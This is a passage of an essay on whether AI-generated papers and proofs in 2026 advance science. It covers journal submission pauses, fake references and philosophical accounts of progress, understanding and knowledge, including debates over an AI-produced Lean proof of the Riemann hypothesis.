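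Other journals temporarily stopped accepting new work. Sargsyan, in *ESAIM*, announced that a French probability journal would close to submissions from 19 October to 8 November 2026, as part of an initiative with five others. The editors wanted time to revise their policies and blamed the volume of submissions mainly on AI. One of the five, *Bernoulli*, paused in solidarity and then adopted new AI rules for authors, reviewers and editors, according to the Bernoulli Society. The journal *in education* (2026) also closed to submissions for about five weeks in the summer and introduced an AI policy when it reopened.

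Several Chinese journals have gone further and refuse manuscripts that authors have only polished with AI. According to the press report *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (钟, 2026), the editors of one journal had found altered quotations, invented sources and made-up historical facts. Another journal argued that an author's ideas can't be separated from their wording, but admitted it had no reliable way to detect AI. Such a ban mostly restrains honest authors, including those who need the most help with language.

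Fake references are easier to count than empty ideas. Universe Magazine describes a Columbia University study of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found a fake reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose about tenfold but is still below 0.4 per cent of papers. A fake reference shows that nobody checked it, but the paper's finding may still be correct. An AI system that looks up its sources can also write an empty paper without any fake references.

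arXiv treats such references as sufficient grounds for a penalty. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a one-year suspension if their paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

Retractions are a slower measure because journals can take years to issue them, though a prominent preprint may be withdrawn much sooner. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of its October mathematics release. Few authors can expect so many experts to read their work that quickly, so a low retraction rate elsewhere may only mean that nobody has checked the papers for errors.

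### How output could rise while progress slows

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that producing more papers may not help science and may even harm it. They compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is caused by a tollbooth, which stands for the work of absorbing results, finding errors and deciding which theories to keep. If that work limits progress, writing papers faster only adds to the backlog. In the earlier example of a flood of submissions, readers with limited time found fewer advances even though more existed.

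Faster production could also help a bad theory last longer. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth could improve their predictions by adding smaller circles to the orbits. A tool that made this easy would have let them publish many papers with accurate predictions, and given them less reason to ask whether the Earth was at the centre.

Checking for correctness would not remove the problem. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, imagines software that mass-produces questions resembling important ones and other software that tries to answer them. Even a low success rate would yield a steady supply of papers. Unlike the fake research that existing paper mills sell, these papers could be correct. Even if Lean verified every theorem, mathematicians would still have to find out which ones were worth knowing.

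The argument is weaker if AI speeds up checking and explaining results as well as producing them. Mathematicians used AI to shorten OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros to three pages within weeks, which suggests that this can happen. But that result was famous, and the editors of the probability journals had no such help with thousands of ordinary ones.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe a less visible danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024). They argue that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do, in three ways:

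- Explanatory depth: a chemist with a model that predicts accurately which drugs are toxic may feel that they know why those drugs are toxic.
- Exploratory breadth: a team may test every hypothesis that suits its AI tools and take these for all the hypotheses worth testing.
- Objectivity: people may treat a model's answer as neutral, although it reflects the data and choices that went into the model.

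The second of these would help explain why a narrowing of topics could go unnoticed. Each team sees its own output growing and has no reason to notice the questions that nobody is asking. Models from different companies also produce similar hypotheses, which would make the narrowing even harder to notice, because a team that consulted a second model would feel it was getting an independent opinion.

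One objection is that scientists have always depended on instruments and colleagues whose work they couldn't fully check. A biologist can use a microscope well without understanding optics. Messeri and Crockett can reply that colleagues trained in different places tend to make different mistakes, whereas thousands of laboratories may now share one model's mistakes. But their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often scientists have illusions of understanding. An experiment could measure this by asking researchers to rate their understanding of a result, with and without AI help, and then testing that understanding with questions.

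*When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) suggests a partial remedy for mathematics. Authors would explain why they chose a problem and what angle they took. They would also identify which steps in the argument limit the result and which steps other people could reuse. A colleague could then question the reasoning as well as the conclusion. An author who can't supply any of this probably hasn't understood the proof.

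### Replies to the pessimists

Counting papers and citations is a poor way to measure progress, which weakens the pessimistic conclusions as much as the optimistic ones. Neither AI users' fivefold advantage in citations nor their narrower range of topics shows whether they made more or fewer advances than other researchers. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrated effort can help researchers replicate findings and reach practical solutions. When a new disease appears, for instance, it makes sense for many laboratories to study the same virus.

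Scientists who use AI also differ from those who don't. They may have more money, better data or more ambition, which would have led them to publish more even without AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, which rules out some of these differences as explanations. But two scientists with equal records at 30 can have very different plans, and the team says it can't fully establish cause and effect. A funder could get a much clearer answer by giving AI tools to a random half of its applicants and following both groups.

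Most of the data are also old for this subject. Kusumegi's data end in June 2024, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the language-model era preliminary. Ding and colleagues count citations over ten years, so their method can't yet measure ChatGPT's effects. None of these studies covers the models that began to solve famous problems in 2026. Better models could write more papers that contain real advances, or they could make empty papers harder to spot. The figures on submissions and pauses are recent, but they measure only the volume and the strain it causes.

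Evidence from grant applications is more recent and somewhat worrying. Ding and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues (2026) on proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Proposals written with AI help were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. A funder that rewards such proposals could narrow science directly, because it has less money left for other work.

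### Averages and single discoveries

We can learn little about the ordinary use of AI from a famous discovery. If AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would still not know whether a typical AI-assisted biology paper is any good, whether reviewers have time to read it, or which questions biologists have stopped asking. Such effects are small in each case but large in total, so only studies of many papers can detect them. These studies also include the mediocre work that nobody announces.

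Those studies have the opposite weakness, because a few extraordinary results hardly affect an average. AlphaFold would make almost no difference to the spread of 310,957 papers. A count of papers would include 722 from OpenAI's October release but not the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released as code without a paper. In the same year, AI could settle a question open since 1859 and make the average journal harder to run.

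Researchers could combine the strengths of both approaches by randomly sampling papers from, say, 2021 and 2026 and asking specialists to check each one. The specialists would rerun the code, repeat some of the experiments and search for earlier versions of the idea. A few hundred papers would be enough to detect a large change in the share that are correct and new, though specialists would have to wait longer to judge how many were important.

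## What counts as progress in knowledge

Specialists can check a sample of papers to find out which results are correct and new. To say which ones advanced knowledge, they also need to agree on what an advance is. Suppose a computer certifies a theorem, but nobody can explain the proof. Two specialists who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether mathematics has advanced, because one of them thinks that somebody has to understand the proof first.

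Philosophers have four main accounts of scientific progress: getting nearer the truth, solving problems, accumulating knowledge and increasing understanding. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who defends the account based on truth, compares them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002). All four concern improvements in how science represents the world, so a bigger budget or a better microscope isn't progress in itself. Finnur Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, would say the microscope promotes progress but does not constitute it.

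### Getting nearer the truth

Scientists often make progress by replacing one false theory with another. Newton's mechanics is not exactly true, but it was better than Galileo's. Karl Popper explained this progress by arguing that successive theories can come closer to the truth. He called one theory closer than another if it had more true consequences and fewer false ones, but this definition fails when both theories are false.

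Niiniluoto measures distance from the truth instead. Take the question of how many planets orbit the sun, and allow answers from 0 to 20. An answer can be a single number or a list of alternatives, such as "9 or 20". Its truthlikeness is

$$1 - aD_{\min} - bD_{\text{sum}}.$$

$D_{\min}$ is the distance from the true number, 8, to the nearest alternative in the answer, divided by 20. $D_{\text{sum}}$ adds up the distances of all the alternatives, scaled so that a list of every number from 0 to 20 scores 1. It penalises answers that leave bad alternatives open. The weights $a$ and $b$ are a matter of choice, and Niiniluoto often makes $a$ twice as large as $b$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, the scores are:

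| Answer | Truthlikeness |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.97 |
| 9 or 20 | 0.94 |
| "I don't know" (anything from 0 to 20) | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.61 |

A slightly wrong answer is much better than admitting ignorance, but a badly wrong one is worse. New information can also mislead, even if it is true. If the right number is 8, someone who believes it is 9 or 20 and then learns, correctly, that it is 8 or 20 will conclude that it is 20.

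Researchers can't calculate these scores for an open question, because they don't know the true answer. Niiniluoto therefore distinguishes real progress from estimated progress, the progress that the evidence suggests. A referee who accepts a paper is only estimating progress, and a machine that learns to impress referees can raise that estimate without making real progress.

The standard objection is that a belief can bring science nearer the truth by luck. The French scientist René Blondlot believed he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, but he relied on subjective observations that were highly unreliable in the circumstances. Although N-rays do not exist, the philosopher Alexander Bird asks us to imagine that they do. Blondlot's belief would then have brought physics nearer the truth, but only by luck, and Bird thinks that is not progress.

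### Solving problems

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, thought that science progresses by solving puzzles and making accurate predictions, and that a new theory keeps most of the old one's ability to do so. His account of progress left out truth. Larry Laudan made this approach more systematic by adding up the empirical problems a theory solves, weighted by importance, and subtracting the conceptual problems it creates and the problems that only its rivals can solve.

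The main attraction of this account is that scientists can tell when they are making progress. Laudan argued that a goal is rational only if people can recognise when they have reached it, and nobody can check directly whether a deep theory is true. The indistinguishability test has a similar appeal because it also relies on a research community's own standards.

Both have the same weakness, that a community can be wrong. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had also offered a theory of why, his contemporaries could have considered the problem solved, although the blood does nothing to diamonds. Bird uses this example against Kuhn and Laudan, and Dellsén makes the same point with medieval theories of why bloodletting cures disease.

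It is also unclear how to count problems. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which could count as one solved problem or infinitely many, one for the planet's position at each moment.

Yafeng Shan's newer version of this account defines progress as proposing more useful problems and solutions, which other researchers must be able to use repeatedly in further work. It suits the beginnings of genetics, when biologists had to work out what to ask as well as how to answer it. Dellsén objects that physicists made progress each time they applied Newton's mechanics to another phenomenon, even though the method and the kinds of problem were already established.

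### Accumulating knowledge

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that progress is "precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge". Knowledge requires both truth and justification, so this definition excludes Oresme's belief, which was false, and the imaginary Blondlot's, which was true but unjustified.

The account also counts routine work as progress. In a 2022 lecture, *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge*, Bird argued that biologists and astronomers have made many modest contributions, such as cataloguing stars, without new understanding.

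False theories are harder for Bird to accommodate. Newton's mechanics is false, so nobody could have known it was true. Bird replies that people could know it was approximately true. Niiniluoto finds this unconvincing because scientists usually state their theories exactly, and because Newton could not have known how large his errors were, which physicists could judge only after Einstein.

In *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), Dellsén uses another of Einstein's achievements against Bird. Brownian motion is the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1905, Einstein showed that particles would move this way if heat consists of moving molecules. But physicists still disagreed about that theory, and Einstein wrote that his information about Brownian motion was too imprecise to tell whether it was the movement he had predicted. He therefore didn't know that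 the theory was true, or even that the predicted movement occurred, but his explanation was a major advance.

Bird could reply that Einstein did learn that the theory would explain the motion if both were real. But Oresme could have learned the same sort of thing about goat's blood and diamonds, and Bird does not want to call that progress.

Dellsén also argues that Bird's account counts too much as progress. Around Berlin, births outside hospitals rose along with the number of storks. Learning this adds to someone's knowledge but doesn't help them explain or predict anything about babies or birds. Bird himself gives the example of a team that counts and classifies the grains of sand on a beach, and he accepts that this would be progress, though slight and insignificant. His account therefore needs a separate measure of importance.

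### Increasing understanding

By Dellsén's 2016 definition, science has progressed if and only if scientists now grasp more correct explanations or predictions of the world than they did before. To grasp an explanation, a person must be able to anticipate what would happen if the circumstances changed, which a student who has only memorised the steps can't do.

Dellsén later described what such a person grasps as a model of what depends on what. A good example is the formula for the time $T$ that a simple pendulum takes to swing back and forth,

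$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}},$$

where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ is the strength of gravity. Anyone who grasps it knows that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and that a heavier weight makes no difference.

He has also changed his view of whose understanding matters. In 2016 it was the scientists' own, but in the later version, science progresses when it publicly releases information that enables scientists, engineers, doctors or other relevant people to understand more. Without the requirement to make information public, a company whose scientists made a discovery and kept it secret would have advanced science. Under this requirement, if a company's AI explains a disease and the company tells nobody, science has not yet progressed.

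Neither version requires justification, so Dellsén has to accept that the imaginary Blondlot made progress if his theory correctly explained something. He compares Blondlot to a sprinter who gets faster by taking drugs. We disapprove of the method, but the sprinter is still faster. Park (2020) replies in *Scientific Understanding, Fictional Understanding, and Scientific Progress* that understanding without belief or justification could explain progress only in science fiction.

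Bird's star catalogue is another difficulty for Dellsén, who would say that collecting such data promotes progress but is not itself progress. This is consistent, but many astronomers would consider a complete map of the nearby stars an advance in itself.

### The four accounts applied to AI

Most of the great discoveries of the past count as progress on all the accounts, because they were true, well supported and illuminating. AI can produce results with only some of these qualities, which may count as progress on some accounts but not on others.

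| | Nearer the truth | Solving problems | Knowledge | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof nobody has understood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little or none in the 2016 version, perhaps more in the later one |
| An accurate predictor that explains nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is reliable | Partly |
| A fluent paper that is wrong | No | Only if the field accepts it (Kuhn and Laudan) | No | No |
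| A true conjecture without support | Yes, if the field accepts it | Only if it solves a problem or poses a useful one | No | Yes, if it helps people explain or predict something |

A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as progress for Laudan because it solves an important problem, and for Bird because the check justifies believing the theorem. Theorems pose a technical difficulty for the truth account because they follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so in a strict logical sense they add nothing. Niiniluoto answers by treating each open question as a separate problem. The proof would change the accepted answer to Riemann's question from "we don't know" to "yes", which is nearer the truth.

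On the understanding account, most of the progress is still to come, because nobody grasps why the theorem holds. But Dellsén also counts prediction as part of understanding, and mathematicians can now be sure how far off the usual estimate of the number of primes can be. They arguably understand the primes slightly better, even without understanding the proof. In the later version of the account, publishing the code might itself be an advance, since others soon began to extract explanations from it. The definition leaves unclear how much work readers can put in before the information no longer counts as having "enabled" them to understand.

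Each correct prediction an AI predictor makes is a true answer to a question, so it counts as progress under the truth and problem-solving accounts. It can also be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, since reliability "is what transforms true belief into knowledge" (*From Hallucination to Reliability*, 2025). People then know that the prediction holds, but not why.

Dellsén argues that someone who can predict storms from many different barometer readings partly understands the weather, even if they cannot explain storms. But they must also be able to cope when circumstances change. A network that predicts planetary orbits but gets the forces wrong gives its users, at most, a narrow understanding of planets.

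A paper whose main claim is false and takes readers further from the truth fails on the truth, knowledge and understanding accounts, however well it reads. It can pass only on Kuhn's or Laudan's account, and only while the field accepts its solution. Laudan could say that the field will eventually notice the mistake, when a rival theory handles the problem better. But the paper would still count as progress until then, which seems a better reason to reject the account than to accept the paper. Shan's version does better when the paper describes an experiment that never took place, because nobody else will be able to make the experiment work.

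Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift long before there was enough evidence to know that it happened. Bird would not count accepting the theory at that time as progress, but Dellsén would, because the theory correctly explained much of the Earth's history. Rowbottom (2008), in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress*, suggests that justification may be only a means to progress, useful because it helps scientists find the truth.

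This disagreement has limited practical effect. A system that generates a million conjectures will probably include some true ones, and on Dellsén's account people could make progress by adopting those. But they would need evidence to know which ones to adopt. Laboratories have made only a tiny share of the crystals that GNoME predicted, so they also have to choose carefully which to make.

The choice of account therefore matters most for the unexplained proof. The test of advance is closest to Bird's account because it requires a correct and well-supported result but not an explanation. It also requires the result to be important, which his account leaves open.

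### Thurston on progress in mathematics

Mathematicians had their own version of the understanding account long before Dellsén's. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, set it out in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He rejected the question of how they prove theorems because it presupposes that theorems are their goal, and wrote that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

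Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man, he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and some were advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting questions remained. But few people had the background to read his papers easily, and his colleagues had wanted to understand the subject, not just have the answers.

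When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put most of his effort into explaining his ways of thinking. He was slow to publish all the proofs he knew, which left theorems for others to prove, and that field flourished.

Thurston also discussed the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. He thought it arose because people wanted a proof they could understand as well as the knowledge that the theorem held, and that it had little to do with whether the theorem was true.

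Bird could argue that Thurston's proofs were progress all along and that the field declined afterwards. But if one person's correct theorems can discourage others from studying a subject, a company that releases hundreds at once could do the same. So far, the mathematicians who shortened OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros have been encouraged rather than discouraged. Unlike Thurston's colleagues, they had AI to explain the proof to them.

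### How a machine could contribute to understanding

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks have proposed a practical test of whether scientists understand something. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations, and they can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. For example, someone who understands gases can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, without working out by how much.

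Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, chose a theory of understanding that appealed to them because it judges understanding by what scientists can do. If a computer found the best battery material yet, the discovery could transform technology, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the underlying principle elsewhere without a computer. For the same reason, Krenn and colleagues say that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not directly provide understanding, though people may gain some by studying its results.

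They collected dozens of stories from scientists about gaining new ideas with the help of computers, and describe three ways in which a machine could contribute:

- As a microscope, it shows people what they can't observe. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed that the sugars attached to it have functions nobody had known about. This changed how researchers thought about such sugars more generally.
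- As a muse, it produces a surprise that people then explain. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected ordinary NH₃. They recognised a familiar process from acid–base chemistry, in which molecules exchange a hydrogen nucleus, and could then apply the idea to other materials without a simulation.
- As an agent of understanding, it generalises from observations and carries a concept over to new phenomena itself.

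Krenn and colleagues found no machine that had acted as an agent of understanding. A stronger candidate today is Claude, which proposed using a long chain of operations to imitate an idea from a simpler problem while working on the Riemann hypothesis. This fits their description of carrying over a concept. However, Alpöge had steered the work towards combining the two ideas, and one case doesn't show that Claude could do the same with other concepts.

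The microscope and the muse both depend on people to reach the understanding, so on the understanding account the machine only promotes progress that people make. This division may become less clear as scientists get used to the machines. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recall that two decades ago some astronomers said simulations were not real theory, because they thought understanding required equations solved by hand. Astronomers now accept simulations as a normal part of understanding how galaxies develop. Ting and colleagues think astronomers could come to accept opaque AI models in a similar way if they learn when to trust them and how to check them.

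They also stress that understanding has to be communicable, so that other people can reconstruct it for themselves. By that standard, a model that helps one astronomer make good predictions has not yet added much to understanding in astronomy.

### Labelling results that nobody understands

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, October 2026) proposes tracking the difference between verified and understood findings. A verified finding is one whose correctness researchers have checked by an accepted method, such as replication or a formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest. Heidari and Mohseni call a verified finding potential progress until it is understood.

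They propose four rules:

1. A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why the result holds.
2. An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give credit for it.
4. Researchers begin with the results that many others depend on, those that affect decisions about what to pursue, and those whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse.

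People may use verified findings in the meantime, so the proposal does not hold back useful discoveries. For example, a treatment that works in clinical trials could go to patients with the label attached. The rule about dependence is useful because if fifty papers build on one unexplained theorem, their readers might otherwise assume that somebody understands all of it.

Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that what counts as "potential progress" depends on which account of progress is used. On Bird's account, a verified finding is already progress. Heidari and Mohseni rely on Dellsén's 2016 account, but by 2021 Dellsén was defining progress as an increase in our potential to understand. By that definition, what they call potential progress might already be actual progress.

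A fair proposal should apply the same standard to human results. Few people understand the most specialised parts of mathematics or physics, and few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding belongs to a community, so not every member needs to have it. If five specialists can explain a theorem and answer questions about it, the community understands it. So a result is not demoted just because few people can follow it.

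But the community must also pass its understanding on to new researchers, and some human results could fail this condition. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, in hundreds of papers over several decades. The experts have been rewriting the proof, partly because many of them are old and few younger people know all of it. If they all died before finishing, the theorem would still be true, but by Heidari and Mohseni's definition it would be only verified and no longer understood.

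Some human results have never met the standard. Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Their definitions would demote these results too, but their first rule requires a label only for results found by AI. Labelling every unexplained result, whoever found it, would be more consistent and would give researchers a better list of things to explain.

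A yes-or-no label would often be too crude, because understanding comes in degrees. Within days of the Riemann proof's release, mathematicians could describe its overall structure but not justify all the hard steps. A label in a published paper also goes out of date, sometimes within weeks. People could record in a public database which parts of a result they can explain, and update it as they learn more.

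## Objections to counting AI results as knowledge

Some critics deny that people even know that a "verified but not understood" result is true. They think either that people must be able to follow a proof to know its conclusion, or that knowledge needs somebody who has it. Others accept that the results are correct but doubt their originality. They say that AI only recombines what people have written, or that it answers questions without asking new ones or changing the concepts.

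### A proof that nobody can follow

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, they had a computer check well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to work through by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko examined the proof of the four-color theorem and argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it from beginning to end and take it in. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein required only that people could recognise and reproduce a proof, not that it be short or easy.

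Tymoczko accepted the theorem, but he argued that anyone who accepts its proof has to change their idea of what a proof is, because part of the evidence is that a machine gave a certain output. He imagined a community of Martians that includes a mathematical genius called Simon. At first the others check Simon's results and find them correct. Then Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the Martians begin to write "Simon says" in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought citing a computer was much the same. People have good grounds for trusting computers, but those grounds come from engineering and physics rather than mathematics.

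De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and they don't think the Riemann code has done so. People take most of what they believe on someone's word, but anyone with the right training can in principle check a proof "without having to trust anyone else". That works only if people can grasp the ideas in the proof and pass them on. Human proofs make this possible even though they leave gaps and often contain small mistakes. The usual explanation is that a mathematician could expand them into formal proofs with every step written out, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

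Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, also argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value. Enayat supports this point with a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which mathematicians can type any statement into a machine called PYTHIAGORA and learn at once whether it is true. If they only wanted to know what is true, they could stop proving things. But mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they have already proved, because a new proof can contain a method that works elsewhere or connect two fields.

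The Riemann hypothesis is a particularly good example of this objection. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, so the answer did not surprise them. They had mainly hoped to learn why it was true.

One could reply with the definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago, which Nesterov (2026) sets out in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A proof is a sequence of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where each $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. The definition doesn't mention a reader, so the Riemann code qualifies as a proof. But this won't persuade De Toffoli and Duede, who know the formal ideal and reject it.

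A formal check by computer gave more certainty than expert review in the case of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* recounts that, four years after Thomas Hales announced a proof, a panel of 12 referees was 99 per cent certain that it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that produced a formal proof, which a computer checked in full.

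A Lean proof also preserves much of the independence that De Toffoli and Duede value. A mathematician who doubts the Riemann result can check it without relying on Anthropic, because the compact edition compiles on an ordinary computer in an hour or two. They still have to trust the hardware and the checking program, and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but that is much less to examine than the whole proof. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) points out that people had vetted the formal statement beforehand, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

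Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, compares mathematicians to astronomers who have always been their own telescopes, and says AI is separating the two roles. It would be strange to deny that astronomers have knowledge of things nobody could see without an instrument, but they need good reason to trust the instrument. The philosopher Paul Teller made a related reply to Tymoczko in 1980. He argued that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is one, so a computer changes how we check proofs but not what a proof is.

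Trusting a checked proof is different from trusting whatever a language model writes. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "Bixonimania", an invented disease that appeared in preprints by a researcher who did not exist. Several AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, repeated it as fact, and so did human researchers who relied on them. Riehl made a similar distinction on Science Friday, saying there is an argument for throwing away an AI proof if it is written in ordinary language and nobody can understand it, and asking for a formal version instead.

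Whether people can survey a proof also changes over time. Alpöge later admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke, and Landymore gives the real length of the written version as about 60,000. Reading that at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years, but the shortened proof would take less than five months if Jay's rough estimate of its length is right. Riehl expects people to respond to an opaque AI proof by looking for their own. Those people also have more to work with than Rav's mathematicians, because the Lean code contains every step, while PYTHIAGORA gives only a verdict.

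People won't necessarily understand the results, though. Enayat expects certified proofs to accumulate much faster than people can make sense of them. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) thinks human understanding can deepen even as mathematics depends less on it, but warns that this understanding could stall if universities don't adapt.

The Lean check establishes the Riemann hypothesis, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that most of the understanding is missing. Still, "empty triumph" is too strong, since an answer can be valuable before anyone can explain it. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication is a better example of this than the Riemann hypothesis, because many experts had believed the opposite. Part of Tymoczko's point also holds, since people's confidence in such theorems rests partly on evidence about machines, and they should say so.

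### Knowledge without anyone who knows

Most philosophers think that knowledge requires belief as well as truth and good grounds, and a language model may not have beliefs. If a company's machines proved a thousand theorems overnight and nobody looked at the proofs, it would sound odd to say that human knowledge had grown.

Karl Popper would have counted an AI result as knowledge even before anyone had read it. In a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he distinguished knowledge in somebody's mind from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments that people can write down and examine. One of his examples was a set of logarithm tables printed by a computer, which he thought contained knowledge even if nobody consulted them for years.

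He supported this by imagining two disasters. In one, people lose their machines and forget how to make and use them, but keep their libraries and the ability to learn from books. Civilisation can then recover after much suffering. In the other, they lose the libraries too, and recovery takes thousands of years. The books must therefore contain something important that is not in anyone's head at the time.

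But Popper's objective knowledge includes false theories, since people can criticise and learn from them, so a fabricated paper with a mistaken theory would count too. His argument shows that knowledge can exist on paper or in code, but it doesn't establish which machine outputs are worth having. He also thought that a book is a book because somebody could understand it, so it's doubtful that even he would count a proof that no one could ever decipher.

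Another reply is that a community can know what none of its members knows alone. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, discusses an experimental physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could vouch for all of it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it rather than any one person.

For the Riemann proof, some people checked the formal statement, others wrote the checking programs, and others are working out the structure of the argument. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the blogger Persiflage (2026) looks forward to learning more about the proof "as we collectively come to understand it".

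This reply doesn't cover the thousand theorems on the company's server, because the community can't know what it can't access. Publishing them would help, unless they were lost among a million others. So the objection fails against results that people have checked and released, but it still has some force against output that nobody has read. To call that output knowledge, one would have to accept Popper's broad use of the word.

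### Recombining what people wrote

Even before the results of 2026, some people had argued carefully that AI can't produce anything original. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that language models learn to predict from past data, whereas people can form a theory that goes against the data and then test it. Their main example was the Wright brothers. Around 1900, experts doubted that heavier-than-air flight was practical, and many attempts had failed. A model trained on the writing of the time would have repeated those doubts. The Wrights broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and experimented on each.

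Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar argument in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*. He compared language models to excellent students who answer every exam question but don't make good researchers, because they never challenge what their teachers say. He expected "yes-men on servers" rather than a data centre full of geniuses.

In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* set a demanding standard for a conceptual discovery. Explaining the discovery in words should make a person say "I get it now" and enable them to build on it. The commentary cited August Kekulé's discovery of the ring structure of benzene as an example and found nothing comparable from a language model. It predicted years of argument about whether AI's ideas were new and useful, although its author hoped to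 be wrong.

| Prediction | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| A model will repeat the prevailing view (Felin and Holweg; Wolf) | Wrong in mathematics: OpenAI's models disproved the unit-distance conjecture and showed that many experts were wrong about matrix multiplication |
| No indisputable breakthrough will come soon (RAND) | Wrong: the unit-distance result came eleven months later |
| Mathematics may be the easiest field for AI to make discoveries in (RAND) | Right so far |
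| It will be hard to tell how much credit AI deserves (RAND) | Right: mathematicians disagreed about Navier–Stokes |
| Models will not ask questions that nobody has thought of (Wolf) | Mostly right so far |

Jedlička judged, before the results of September to November, that AI's discoveries had already refuted the strongest versions of the claim that AI only recombines existing material. But the mathematical results don't refute everything Felin and Holweg wrote, since proving a theorem is very different from building an aeroplane.

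OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros is now a plausible candidate for a conceptual discovery, even by the RAND commentary's standard. Its conceptual change is much smaller than Darwin's or Einstein's, which the commentary also mentioned, but people understood the idea and Alpöge built on it.

A more basic problem with the objection is that recombination can produce new knowledge. Don Swanson, the information scientist who linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, called such discoveries "undiscovered public knowledge". He started from Popper's idea that published knowledge exists independently of anyone's mind. If one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another group that doesn't cite the first shows that B affects C, then the two groups together suggest that A affects C, even if nobody has noticed. Swanson made a new connection between published findings about fish oil, blood thickness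 and Raynaud's syndrome, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients.

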